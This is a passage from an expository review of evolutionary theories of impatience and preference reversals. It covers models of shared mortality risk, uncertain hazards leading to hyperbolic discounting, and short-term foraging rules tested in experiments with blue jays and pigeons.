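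Shared disasters could therefore explain part of the gap in humans, but probably not most of it. Robson and Robalino argue that a rate of about 5 percent covers most estimates from outside the laboratory. But even that rate requires high fertility and very destructive crashes, and it is well below the estimates of 12 to 20 percent that prompted the theory.

### When disasters strike some ages harder

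Deaths may be concentrated at certain ages, as when an epidemic kills mainly the old or predators kill mainly the young. Robson and Samuelson model this by adding small, random shocks for each age to the shock that everyone shares. If the age-specific shocks are all equally variable and every pair is equally correlated, the discount rate falls with age.

This happens because variability reduces long-run growth, and the reduction depends on the square of the share of reproduction exposed to each shock. Suppose females can breed at ages one, two and three, are equally fertile at each, and would otherwise value births at all three ages equally. Two-thirds of their lifetime reproduction is exposed to the risk of dying before age two, and one-third to the risk of dying between ages two and three. Postponing a birth from age one to age two adds to the first share, and postponing it from two to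 three adds to the second. Because the reduction rises with the square of each share, the first delay adds twice as much to it as the second.

Here, a young individual discounts the next few years more steeply than distant ones, which resembles present bias. But Robson and Samuelson point out that this produces no preference reversals because, as in Rogers's calculations, the discount rate depends on age rather than on the length of the delay.

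Even the decline in the discount rate with age depends on which death rates vary. In Robson and Samuelson's counterexample, shared shocks affect only newborns, and newborns with mothers of different ages suffer different shocks. If fertility is the same at every age, the discount rate rises with age, which is a bias towards the future. Young mothers are the most numerous, so a bad year for their newborns disrupts population growth more than a bad year for the newborns of old mothers. This reduces the value of early births. Robson and Samuelson don't claim that the example is realistic, but it shows that shared risk doesn't always produce a present bias.

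### An objection from continuous time

Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes challenged the idea that shared risk is worse than idiosyncratic risk in a 2013 working paper, later published as *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017). They modelled births and deaths as continuous rates instead of yearly totals. If a population grows at 10 percent a year half of the time and shrinks at 10 percent a year the other half, its long-run growth is zero, the average of the two rates. Shared fluctuations in the rates therefore do not lower long-run growth. Heller and Robson (2021) note that this equivalence between shared and idiosyncratic risk holds if fertility and mortality do not depend on age.

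Robson and Samuelson (2019) reply in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* that the two results don't conflict. Growing continuously at 10 percent for a year multiplies a population by 1.105, and shrinking at 10 percent multiplies it by 0.905. A population that does one and then the other returns to its original size, as its average growth rate of zero implies, even though its average factor is 1.005. Shared risk therefore appears harmful if we compare it with steady growth at the average factor, but not if we compare it with steady growth at the average rate.

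They also show that the harm returns, even with continuous rates, once females must reach a certain age before breeding. Suppose females start breeding at 15 and then average 0.1 daughters a year for life. If fertility switches between 0.05 and 0.15, staying at each level for long periods, growth averages about 0.25 percentage points a year less than with a constant 0.1. But in their model, shared changes in mortality remain harmless if the rate is the same at all ages. Changes in mortality at only one age can even speed up growth, if they are small and rare.

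That is a problem for the explanation of impatience, which relies on changes in mortality that affect all ages equally. If we average mortality as a continuous rate, the discount rate exactly equals growth plus mortality, and the excess in the last column of the table disappears. The discount rate itself is the same under either method, at 3.8 percent a year in the case where 40 percent survive a crash every fifty years.

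It therefore matters whether estimates of ancestral mortality include crashes. Someone who measured mortality only in ordinary years would get 2 percent and miss 1.8 points of the discount rate in that case. The objection also applies less directly to crashes than to gentler fluctuations, because in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, disasters that reduce a population instantly do make shared risk worse than idiosyncratic risk.

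### Do people avoid shared risk?

If shared risk reduced our ancestors' reproduction, people may have evolved to dislike it more than an equal risk faced alone. Robson and Robalino describe experiments that Ryan Oprea and Robalino reported in 2024 to test this. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. The subject earned a fixed amount per box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes. Subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

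In one social version, a subject's choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks, and all 31 people faced the same laser. The subject's own odds were unchanged, but people chose more cautiously. The estimated parameter for willingness to take risks, which equals 1 for someone indifferent to risk, was 0.738 when subjects played alone and 0.0118 lower in the social version. Robson and Robalino report that this drop is statistically significant and similar in size to the difference between men and women. It is still small, and would change the best choice by only about a fifth of a box for someone with the average parameter.

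To check whether subjects just disliked gambling with other people's money, Oprea and Robalino let them choose only their own stacks while seeing the stacks of 30 others who faced the same laser. Subjects were again more cautious than when alone. In another version, the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so a shot that hit the others was more likely to miss it. Subjects then took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that they had merely been copying the cautious choices they saw.

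The results fit an evolved dislike of shared risk. But none of the choices involved waiting for a reward, so the experiments test an assumption about risk, not the claim that disasters made people impatient.

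## Does uncertainty about delayed rewards explain changes of mind?

An individual who waits for a reward may die before receiving it, but the reward may also disappear. Crows may strip a bush before the fruit ripens, a rival may steal a carcass, or a friend may forget a debt. Animals presumably lose food far more often than they lose their lives, so this risk might explain why they discount delayed rewards faster than their death rates warrant. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, proposed that it also explains why discount rates fall with delay.

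### From an unknown risk to a hyperbola

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the reward disappears. If it is a known constant h, a reward has a chance of e^(−hD) of lasting through a delay D, so a reward of amount A is worth

V = A × e^(−hD)

A constant risk of losing a delayed reward produces exponential discounting. With a hazard of 0.1 per day, a reward has a 37 percent chance of lasting 10 days and a 5 percent chance of lasting 30.

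Usually, though, an animal doesn't know the hazard. Some bushes are on the crows' route and others aren't, and a bird that has just found a bush can't tell which sort it is. Said, in *Hyperbolic discounting*, sets out how Sozou handles this. The animal starts with a prior, meaning a distribution of beliefs held before any evidence comes in. In Sozou's case the prior is exponential with mean k, so low hazards are more common than high ones:

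p(h) = (1/k) × e^(−h/k)

To find the chance that the reward is still there after a delay D, we average e^(−hD) over all the possible hazards:

∫ (1/k) × e^(−h/k) × e^(−hD) dh = 1/(1 + kD), with h running from 0 to infinity

Multiplying by A gives the hyperbolic formula, V = A/(1 + kD). In this derivation, the constant k, which psychologists fit to an animal's choices, is the average hazard that the animal expects.

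Averaging has this effect because dangerous bushes lose their fruit early. Suppose that half of all bushes have a constant hazard of 0.19 per day and half have a constant hazard of 0.01, for an average of 0.10. Out of 1,000 bushes of each kind, about 3 of the dangerous ones and 741 of the safe ones still have fruit after 30 days. The average hazard among those bushes is about 0.011, because nearly all of them are safe ones. A reward that lasts 30 days will therefore probably last 40, and an animal that plans ahead should discount those last ten days only lightly.

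Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general version, in which the prior is a gamma distribution with mean k and a shape parameter n:

V = A × (1 + kD/n)^(−n)

The discount rate at delay D is then k/(1 + kD/n). A small n means that hazards vary widely, and a large n means that they are nearly all close to k. Sozou's exponential prior is the case n = 1. With k = 0.1 per day, the formula gives:

| Shape n | Chance that the reward lasts 30 days | Discount rate at 30 days (per day) |
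|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 11% | 5.7% |
| Known hazard | 5% | 10% |

The discount curve is therefore an exact hyperbola only if hazards have a particular spread, and there is no obvious reason why ancestral bushes should have had it. But any uncertainty about a constant hazard makes the discount rate decline somewhat as the delay grows. The rate can't fall below the lowest hazard the animal considers possible, though. If every bush loses its fruit at a rate of at least 2 percent a day, the discount rate stays above 2 percent a day however long the delay.

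Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend the argument from the risk posed by crows or rivals to the risk that the other party will break a promise. Doubt about the promise adds a discount rate that falls as the wait gets longer, on top of any preference for having things sooner.

### A learner keeps to its plan

Sozou's derivation gives diminishing impatience. We can check whether it also gives reversals by applying it to the earlier choice between 10 units and 15 units ten days later, with an average hazard of 0.1 per day. Thirty days before the smaller reward is due, the 10 units are worth 2.5 and the 15 units are worth 3.0, so the animal plans to wait for the 15.

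Now let 30 days pass with nothing lost. This is evidence that the hazard is low. When the animal updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, it again has an exponential distribution, but with a lower mean:

k/(1 + 30k) = 0.1/(1 + 3) = 0.025

The 15 units are still ten days away, so they are worth 15/(1 + 0.025 × 10) = 12. The other reward is available immediately and worth 10, so the animal keeps to its plan.

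The 15 units are worth 1.2 times as much as the 10 units on both days. Thirty days earlier, each reward had a one in four chance of surviving those 30 days. Once the days have passed safely, both values are four times as high, so their ratio is the same.

To reverse its preference, the animal would have to ignore 30 days of evidence, treat the choice as new, and go back to the old average hazard of 0.1. The 15 units would then be worth only 7.5, and the animal would take the 10.

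Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal, since someone who planned to wait should become even more determined to do so once the expected hazard has fallen. In the example, the 15-unit reward's lead grows from 0.5 to 2, but only because both rewards have become more likely. The ratio of their values doesn't change, because the learner had already allowed for what 30 safe days would show.

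Part of the confusion comes from the term "preference reversal". In *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, Fawcett, McNamara and Houston distinguish two forms. In one, an animal faces separate choices and is more patient when the same extra delay is added to both rewards. In the other, an animal makes a choice and then changes its mind as the rewards get closer. They list Sozou's paper among several that treat these forms as equivalent. His result applies to separate choices made under the same uncertainty, not to one choice that the animal reconsiders later.

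This helps Sozou's theory explain the laboratory results. The pigeons that Green and colleagues tested made separate choices on separate trials, some just before the food and some well ahead of it. A bird that met an unfamiliar bush on every trial could sensibly switch as they did. But these birds pecked the same keys repeatedly and never lost the food while they waited. If a bird began with an average hazard of 0.1 per second, an hour of waiting without a loss would lower it to about 0.0003. At that level a few seconds' delay hardly matters, and the bird should always take the larger reward.

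Fawcett and colleagues also show that if the hazard is known but the animal could be finding food elsewhere, a one-off choice can produce a reversal opposite to present bias. When both delays are long enough, the animal would lose more food by waiting for the later reward than it would gain, so it should take the sooner one and leave.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule keeps to her plans as long as she discounts time itself, apart from the risk, at a constant rate. This holds whether the hazard rises, falls or is unknown. If it falls, or if she expects it to, her impatience diminishes, but she still does what she planned.

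Halevy argues that mortality can seem like a falling hazard to the person facing it, even though human death rates rise after childhood. People don't know how frail they are, so each year that someone survives is evidence that she is sturdier than she might have been. If this evidence outweighs the effects of ageing, her perceived risk of death falls.

Halevy reports that Omar Azfar extended Sozou's model in 1999 to people who also have a constant time preference, and found diminishing impatience with consistent choices there too. Azfar also noted that an unknown discount rate, unlike an unknown hazard, leads to inconsistency. Averaging over the possible rates gives the same curve in both cases. But people can revise their estimate of a hazard after a month without a loss, which gives them no evidence about how much they care about the future. If nothing changes the weights in the average,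 the person starts each day with the same steep curve and abandons yesterday's plan.

### When one reward becomes certain

Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. He assumes that a reward available today is certain and that the chance of getting a delayed reward falls towards zero as the delay grows. Anyone who maximizes expected utility, which means weighting each outcome's utility by its probability, must then have consistent preferences. Saito concludes that biologists and psychologists cannot explain time inconsistency by combining a changing hazard with expected utility. He lists Sozou, as well as Kagel and colleagues, among those who tried.

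However, people often don't weight outcomes by their probabilities. Thirty days ahead, the learner in the example has a 25 percent chance of getting the 10 units and a 20 percent chance of getting the 15. These chances are so close that the larger reward looks better. When the thirtieth day comes, the chances are 100 percent and 80 percent. Someone who gives extra weight to a sure thing may now take the 10 units, even though both chances have risen in the same proportion. Economists call this the certainty effect. It is a special case of the Allais paradox, a violation of expected utility. Saito proves that, under his assumptions and in continuous time, people show the certainty effect if and only if they discount quasi-hyperbolically.

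Some evidence supports a link between uncertainty and changes of mind. Saito cites an experiment by Thomas Epper, Helga Fehr-Duda and Adrian Bruhin in which the people who distorted probabilities most also had the most steeply falling discount rates, though he notes that other experiments found no such correlation. Reddinger's results are also consistent with a link, since his online workers showed a present bias only when their choice was sure to take effect.

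Even if the certainty effect causes present bias, an evolutionary explanation would still have to account for why natural selection made people overvalue certainty. Saito leaves open whether the certainty effect causes present bias or whether something else, such as temptation, causes both.

### Food that may ripen early

Dasgupta and Maskin's model was the only one Saito knew of that explains preference reversals through risk while keeping expected utility. In their model, the animal is uncertain about both whether and when the reward will arrive.

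They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more and are likely to ripen later. Either bush may ripen early, and crows may strip it first. If a bush is worth V and most likely to ripen at time T, the crows' hazard rate is r, and q is the chance per day of early ripening, then the bush is worth

V × [ ∫ q × e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) × e^(−rT) ], with t running from 0 to T

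The integral covers berries that ripen early, and the other term covers berries that ripen on the expected day.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and expected on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 15 and expected on day 15. Let r be 0.1 and q be 0.03. At the start, the raspberries have a 30 percent chance of ripening early and the blackberries a 45 percent chance. The table shows what each bush is worth to the bird on later days if neither has ripened yet.

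| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The bird should watch the blackberries for the first eight days and then move to the raspberries.

Each passing day brings the expected dates closer, which raises the value of both bushes, and by the same amount when they are equally valuable. It also removes one of the days on which the berries could have ripened early. This lowers the value of the blackberry bush more, because its early meal would have been larger. So whenever the two bushes are equally valuable, the blackberries are about to become worth less than the raspberries. Without any chance of early ripening, the blackberries would be worth 9 percent less than the raspberries on every day, and the bird would never have gone to them.

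The bird's preference really does change as a reward comes near, which never happens with Sozou's learner. But this isn't time inconsistency in the sense used here, because the bird has learned that the blackberries did not ripen early, and it could have planned the move on the first day. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that such a bird would have no reason to commit itself to the blackberries in advance.

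To explain mistakes, they also assume that the animal can judge how much food a bush will give and roughly when, but not how likely the food is to come early. Natural selection therefore gives the animal urges that suit the average case. When it faces a choice where food never comes early, it still has the urge to switch but no longer has a reason to. If an experimenter delivers the food exactly on time and keeps the crows away, the 15 units are the better choice throughout, but a bird with the urges in the table would still give them up after the eighth day.

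Dasgupta and Maskin think the commitment experiments support this. In their simplified description of work by Rachlin and Green and by the psychologist George Ainslie, a pigeon picked one of two rewards and could change its mind later, unless it pecked a third key that prevented this. Few birds used the third key often in early rounds. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often picked the larger reward and then switched to the smaller one. Birds should behave this way if they inherit an urge to switch and learn from experience that switching gets them less food. But birds whose urge had some other origin would behave the same way, so the experiments provide little evidence about early food in particular.

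The theory also depends on facts about timing that would need checking in each species. If there is a period when the raspberries could ripen early but the blackberries could not, a bird that sees no fruit during that period learns only that the raspberries did not ripen early, and it may become more patient. Dasgupta and Maskin rule this out by assuming that the chance of early ripening at any moment is at least as high for the sooner food, but not so much higher that it outweighs the larger size of the later food. They consider this assumption natural but accept that it might fail for some animals, and they call for research on the decisions each species typically faces.

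They also apply the theory to unpleasant tasks. In February most people would rather do seven hours of tax work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to put it off. The mathematics can explain this change if the task might fall due early. Tax returns rarely do, so this must be another case in which an urge persists after the reason for it has gone.

### Rules that pay on average

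Some economists call this kind of behaviour rule-rational. On this view, people adopt rules that do well over all the decisions they apply to, instead of working out the best act each time, and follow them even when a different act would be better. Someone who never lends money to strangers will occasionally turn away an honest borrower, but may still be better off than if she tried to judge each one. Hyperbolic discounting could be such a rule, and the reversals would be a drawback of following it.

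This makes the reversal a by-product, in the sense used earlier. Dasgupta and Maskin's model specifies the rule, the decisions for which it works and why it fails elsewhere. Without these details, a by-product explanation can account for almost any mistake, because a theorist can always suppose that the same behaviour did well in other situations. The explanation is testable only if someone states those situations in advance.

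This explanation also raises the question of why the risk should be part of the animal's preferences. Economists usually separate what someone wants from what is feasible. A bird's liking for berries is a preference, while the chance that the crows will get there first is a fact about its surroundings. An animal that kept the two apart could be patient at a safe bush and hasty at a dangerous one, whereas an animal born with the average risk built into its desires would be too hasty at the first and too patient at the second. Natural selection should therefore favor the animal that estimates the risk and adjusts to it.

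Dasgupta and Maskin reply that the animal can't observe the risk. They agree that if it could, evolution should have equipped it to choose correctly, and the inconsistency would disappear. This reply is reasonable for a bird that visits a bush once, but less convincing for a pigeon that has made the same choice hundreds of times and has learned to peck a key that protects it from its own urge. Dasgupta and Maskin admit that it is something of a puzzle why evolution didn't also provide a way to switch the urge off. They suggest that this might be physiologically difficult, or that learning to commit oneself works well enough.

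### Are real losses frequent enough?

Hazards can explain strong impatience only if animals often lose the food they wait for, whatever shape those hazards give the discount curve. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, accept that group members steal from one another, predators appear, the weather turns and prey escapes. But they found almost no rigorous data on how often these interruptions happen, and they judged that the rates needed to explain the impatience seen in experiments are probably much higher than those in nature.

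Uncertainty about the hazard does little to explain the choices of Green and colleagues' pigeons. If the value of food is proportional to feeding time, the formula with Sozou's exponential prior can't make 2 seconds of food after a 2-second delay worth more than 6 seconds of food after a 6-second delay, because 6/(1 + 6k) is larger than 2/(1 + 2k) for every k. A gamma prior with n = 2 can, and it can also produce the switch to the larger reward when the birds chose well ahead. But the average hazard would have to be above 0.58 per second. Birds would then have to expect to lose 60 percent of their food within 2 seconds and 87 percent within 6, which is too much for waiting to be viable.

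For people, the figures are less absurd but still high. If doubt about being paid were the only reason for the answers Thaler collected, the median respondent must have thought the promise had a 25 percent chance of failing within a month, 70 percent within a year and 85 percent within ten years. Some distrust of a stranger's promise is sensible and may well explain part of the discounting in such surveys, but it is hard to believe that distrust explains all of it.

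In a simulation, an unstable environment can favor steep discounting of future rewards. *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* compares a patient agent, which discounts rewards by 1 percent per step into the future, with an impulsive agent, which discounts them by 35 percent. The simulation occasionally replaced one of the available options with an unfamiliar one. The patient agent collected more reward when this happened on fewer than about 10 percent of trials, and the impulsive agent collected more when it happened more often. But both agents discounted at a constant rate, so the result concerns impatience and not changes of mind.

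Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008), in *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, tested directly whether interruptions matter. They noted that many experiments had shown animals preferring immediate food, but none had included interruptions. They therefore interrupted captive blue jays, varying how often and for how long. They compared the birds' choices with a model of how interruptions should affect them, and the results did not support the hypothesis.

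This counts most against theories in which an animal learns the local hazard and discounts accordingly, because the jays had a hazard to learn about. It counts less against an inherited urge suited to average past conditions, since such an urge need not respond to conditions in a cage. But that explanation depends on how often the jays' ancestors lost food while waiting for it, which biologists have barely begun to measure even in living birds.

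## Can a short-sighted rule bring in the most food?

If wild animals seldom lose the food they wait for, they may have some other reason to hurry. Biologists who study foraging usually assume that an animal should maximize its long-term rate of gain, which is total food divided by total time, including waiting and travel. By this measure, waiting uses up time the animal could have spent getting other food, even if the food it waits for is certain to arrive. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) call this the principle of lost opportunity. Stevens and Stephens point out an exception: a spider loses nothing by taking its time, because its web can catch one fly while it eats another.

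### When to leave a tree

The longer a woodpecker searches a tree, the fewer insects it finds each minute. Suppose it finds 5 in the first minute, 3 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If the next tree is one minute away, the bird does best to leave after two minutes, which gives it 8 insects every three minutes. If the next tree is four minutes away, it should stay for three minutes, because 10 insects every seven minutes is better than 8 every six.

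Biologists call a clump of food like this a patch. The theory predicts that animals will stay longer in each patch when patches are farther apart. Stevens and Stephens report very strong evidence for this from laboratory and field studies of many species.

A self-control task looks like the same problem. Choosing between a smaller, sooner food reward and a larger, later one is like choosing between a short and a long visit to a patch, and the pause between trials is like the flight to the next tree. A longer pause should therefore make animals more willing to wait, but it has almost no effect. Animals often take the smaller reward even when this lowers their long-term rate of food intake.

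In Green and colleagues' experiment, every trial lasted the same time, so a pigeon that took the smaller reward gave up two-thirds of the food it could have had. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* cites more than a dozen works in which animals did not always take the larger reward even though the trials were equally long.

Combining rates with discounting doesn't solve the problem. In 2002 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens built a model in which an animal discounts a whole series of future meals at a constant rate. The model can produce preference reversals only if the discount rate is fairly low. To match the strong preference for immediate food in experiments, the discount rate must be so high that the reversals disappear.

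### One rule, two tasks

Stephens and Anderson (2001), in *The Adaptive Value of Preference for Immediacy*, proposed that animals follow a short-term rule that counts only the time from the choice to the next food. In a patch, this rule leads to the same choice as maximizing the long-term rate of food intake.

To see why, suppose an animal travels for a time τ to reach a patch, waits t₁ there and gets an amount of food B₁. It can then leave for the next patch, or stay for a further time t₂ and get an additional amount B₂. If it always leaves, its long-term rate is B₁/(τ + t₁). If it always stays, the rate is (B₁ + B₂)/(τ + t₁ + t₂). Staying is therefore better if

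(B₁ + B₂)/(τ + t₁ + t₂) > B₁/(τ + t₁)

Multiplying both sides by both denominators and cancelling the term that appears on each side gives

B₂ × (τ + t₁) > B₁ × t₂

which is the same as

B₂/t₂ > B₁/(τ + t₁)

The left side is the food per second from staying, counted from the moment of choice. The right side is the same rate for leaving, since an animal that leaves must travel for τ and wait for t₁ before it eats again. The short-term rule compares these two rates, so an animal that thinks no further than its next food will make the choice that brings in the most food over the whole day.

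This no longer holds in a self-control task. The pause between trials comes after the food and before the next choice, so the short-term rule leaves it out of both options. Suppose an animal can have 2 pellets after 5 seconds or 4 pellets after 35 seconds, with 60 seconds between trials. In the matching patch task, it travels for 60 seconds, gets 2 pellets after 5 seconds, and can wait another 30 seconds for 2 more. The table leaves out the time spent eating.

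| Task | Option | Pellets per second under the short-term rule | Long-term pellets per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | 2 pellets after 5 s | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/65 = 0.031 |
| Self-control | 4 pellets after 35 s | 4/35 = 0.11 | 4/95 = 0.042 |
| Patch | Leave | 2/65 = 0.031 | 2/65 = 0.031 |
| Patch | Stay for 2 more | 2/30 = 0.067 | 4/95 = 0.042 |

The food and the total times are the same in both tasks. In the patch task, an animal that follows the rule stays in the patch, which is the better option. In the self-control task, it takes the 2 pellets and gets about 111 pellets an hour instead of 152.

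The example also shows why changing the pause can affect the choice of an animal that follows the rule in one task but not in the other. If the pause falls to 10 seconds, leaving the patch brings 2 pellets in 15 seconds, or 0.13 a second, so the animal should leave, and following the rule leads it to do so. In the self-control task, the animal still compares 0.40 with 0.11, however long the pause is.

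### Changes of mind under the short-term rule

The rule accounts for preference reversals as well as impatience. In the self-control example, adding 25 seconds to both delays makes the two options equal under the rule, and adding more makes the rule favor the 4 pellets. An animal following the rule would therefore choose the 4 pellets well in advance but switch to the other option just before the food, although it had learned nothing new.

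In the patch task, by contrast, an animal following the rule has no reason to abandon its wait, because staying looks better the longer it waits. After 20 of the 30 seconds, the 2 extra pellets are only 10 seconds away and worth 0.2 pellets a second, while leaving is still worth 0.031. If most natural choices are like this, selection could have produced a rule that causes reversals in the laboratory but rarely in the wild.

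The rule doesn't fully explain the choices of Green and colleagues' pigeons, though. It correctly predicts that they would take the larger reward when both rewards were still far off. But under the rule, 2 seconds of food after a 2-second delay is worth the same as 6 seconds of food after a 6-second delay, and the birds strongly preferred the smaller, earlier reward.

### Blue jays in a patch

Stephens and Anderson tested captive blue jays in both tasks. In the patch task, a light signalled that the bird had reached a patch. The jay hopped to a perch below the light, waited, and received 2 pellets. It could then stay for another 2 or leave and start a new trial. In the self-control task, the same birds chose between 2 pellets sooner and 4 pellets later. Each patch treatment had a matching self-control treatment with the same amounts of food and total times.

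In *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts* (Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie, 2024), the 2 pellets came after 5 or 50 seconds, the 4 pellets came after 60 or 90 seconds, and the pause lasted 30, 60 or 90 seconds. The 4 pellets gave the higher long-term rate of food in nine of the 12 resulting treatments.

In the patch task, the jays tended to stay or leave according to which brought in more food over the long term, and their preference was strong when the difference was large. In the self-control task, they responded only weakly to the same differences and quite often took the smaller amount of food even when this lowered their overall intake.

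The short-term rule predicts this contrast, but the jays were more impatient than it predicts. When the 2 pellets came after 50 seconds, both the rule and the long-term rate favored waiting for the 4 pellets. A jay that followed the rule exactly would have chosen wrongly in only three of the 12 self-control treatments, those in which the 2 pellets came after 5 seconds and the pause was long enough to make waiting worthwhile. Misjudged delays might explain some of the other mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show that the birds were using this rule.

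### The same numbers, a different choice

The choices in the 2001 experiment's two tasks differed when the jays made them. In the self-control task a jay chose between 2 pellets and 4, while in the patch task it had already eaten 2 pellets and chose between staying for 2 more and leaving for 2 from the next patch. The birds might have done better in the patch task because they were comparing different amounts than in the self-control task, as Stephens and Anderson believed, or because they treat leaving a patch as a different kind of decision.

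In *Choice and context*, Stephens and McLinn (2003) tried to distinguish these possibilities. Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe a patch task in which the jay first received the larger amount of food, and could then stay for the smaller amount or leave. If it left, it got the larger amount again after a total of 60 seconds, including the pause. The jay therefore chose between a smaller amount soon and a larger amount after 60 seconds, as in a self-control task. A jay that followed the short-term rule should have made the same choices in both tasks.

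The jays instead chose the larger, later food much more often in the patch task. Stephens and McLinn concluded that their results did not support the hypothesis that the same short-term rule governs both tasks. If a single rule does govern both, they concluded, it is probably more complex.

This is not another case of jays foraging well in patches. Suppose the small amount is 2 pellets after 5 seconds and the large one is 4 pellets. A jay that always stays gets 6 pellets every 65 seconds, or 0.092 a second, while one that always leaves gets 4 every 60 seconds, or 0.067 a second. Staying brings in more food whenever the 2 pellets come within 30 seconds, so a jay that left them behind would look patient but get less food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues question whether the patch and self-control tasks are economically equivalent, and this example is a reason to share their doubt.

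They also suggest that blue jays may simply tend to move on after finding food, because they store food in many places and return to collect it. But this habit can't explain both experiments. In 2001 the jays had to stay to get the larger amount, and they chose it more often than they did in the self-control task.

A second experiment by Stephens and McLinn supports another part of the 2001 theory. For the short-term rule to work in a patch, a bird must treat the travel time and the wait in the next patch as one delay. When Stephens and McLinn varied how much of this delay was travel but kept the total the same, they detected no difference in the jays' choices. Increasing the total made the jays more willing to stay. The same birds that seem to ignore a pause between trials in a self-control task can therefore take an equally long pause into account when it comes between leaving one meal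 and reaching the next.

### Counting only part of the pause

An animal could also count the pause but give it too little weight. In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues argue that animals and people give too little weight to time spent outside an activity compared with time spent in it. They call this the malapportionment hypothesis.

In the self-control example, a bird that counts the full 60-second pause will wait for the 4 pellets. If it counts less than about 25 seconds of the pause (42 percent), it will switch to the 2 pellets. A bird that counts only part of the pause would still respond to it, but too weakly. This is closer to what the jays did than ignoring the pause entirely.

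The same error does no harm in an ordinary patch. In the example, staying yields 0.067 pellets a second and the rest of the cycle yields 0.031. A bird that misjudges how it divides its time between them will get the wrong overall average, but any mixture of the two rates is higher than 0.031, so it will still stay. This fits Sutlief and colleagues' report that animals generally do nearly as well as possible when accepting or refusing a single opportunity, but are too impatient when choosing between two.

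But the results of the 2003 experiment don't fit this theory well either. The theory predicts that jays would take the smaller, sooner food at least as often in that patch task as in the self-control task, but they took it less often.

### Impatience from better timing

In the right setting, a short-term rule can do as well as one based on the long-term rate. This explains why the short-term rule might survive selection, but not why selection would favor it. Stephens, Kerr and Fernández-Juricic (2004) developed the idea further in *Impulsiveness without discounting*, calling it the ecological rationality hypothesis. Stevens and Stephens explain its two main parts.

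Short-sighted rules are good enough for some choices. At any moment, an animal has a default activity, such as searching for prey, which brings in food at a certain rate. Now and then it meets an opportunity, which it can ignore or exploit before returning to the default. Because it goes back to the default either way, it loses little by looking no further than the next food. The choice to leave or stay in a patch has this structure, and Stevens and Stephens suggest that choices of prey and mates often do too.

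The other part gives short-term rules an advantage, because animals judge short times more accurately than long ones. Gibbon (1977), in *Scalar Expectancy Theory and Weber's Law in Animal Timing*, proposed that the spread of an animal's timing errors grows in proportion to the interval. An animal that errs by about 1 second when timing 5 seconds would err by about 10 seconds when timing 50.

Stevens and Stephens compare delays of 3 and 5 seconds with delays of 11 and 13 seconds, which include an extra 8-second pause. Both pairs differ by 2 seconds. But if the animal's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percent of each delay, it will mistake the longer delay for the shorter one about 4 percent of the time in the first pair and 28 percent in the second. Including the pause can therefore make the comparison less reliable, even though the pause is relevant.

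We can apply the same assumptions to the patch task in the table. A bird that uses the short-term rule has to judge whether 30 seconds is shorter than 65, and gets this wrong less than 1 percent of the time. A bird that compares long-term rates has to judge whether 4 pellets every 95 seconds is better than 2 every 65, and gets this wrong about 14 percent of the time. As a result, the short-sighted bird collects about 2.6 percent more food.

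That advantage is small, but selection over many generations could act on it. The advantage depends on how the bird measures time. If it times the 95-second cycle as a whole, its error will be large. If it times the 65 seconds and the 30 seconds separately and adds them, it will make the same choices as the short-sighted bird, and there will be no advantage. The rule also fails in the self-control example, where even a bird that timed perfectly would take the 2 pellets.

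### Constraint or adaptation?

The rival view is that impatience is a constraint that selection never removed. Kagel and colleagues left this possibility open. They observed that a forager's choice can depend on the average length of the two waits, as well as on their difference and the ratio of the rewards, and they modelled this as a time bias that varies. But we can't tell from a model's fit to such choices whether the bias helped the animal's ancestors or only limited them.

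The experiments with jays rule out the simplest constraint explanation, that the birds cannot keep track of a long pause or cannot wait for food. A bird with either limit would do badly in both tasks, but the jays took travel time into account in the patch task and often stayed for the additional pellets.

Animals may still have a narrower limitation, which is trouble learning about pauses that come after food. In the self-control task, an animal must learn that the pause after the food results from the choice it made before the food. Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden, in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, suggest that monkeys don't understand such pauses, and that the usual task may therefore not measure discounting at all. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* points out that the patch task doesn't require this learning, because every delay follows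 a choice and ends in food.

This narrower constraint is compatible with the ecological rationality hypothesis. If wild animals rarely need to link a pause to an earlier choice, there has been little selection for the ability to do so, and lacking it does them almost no harm. Their impatience would then come from a real limitation, but a rule with that limitation would still work well for the choices they usually face.

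The two views differ on how a more patient mutant would have fared in the wild. If its ancestors nearly always chose between continuing and moving on, the mutant would have gained little, and might even have lost food through poorer timing. If animals often had to choose one food and lose another, as when attacking one prey animal frightens off a second, the mutant would have eaten better than its neighbours, and we would need to explain why greater patience did not spread.

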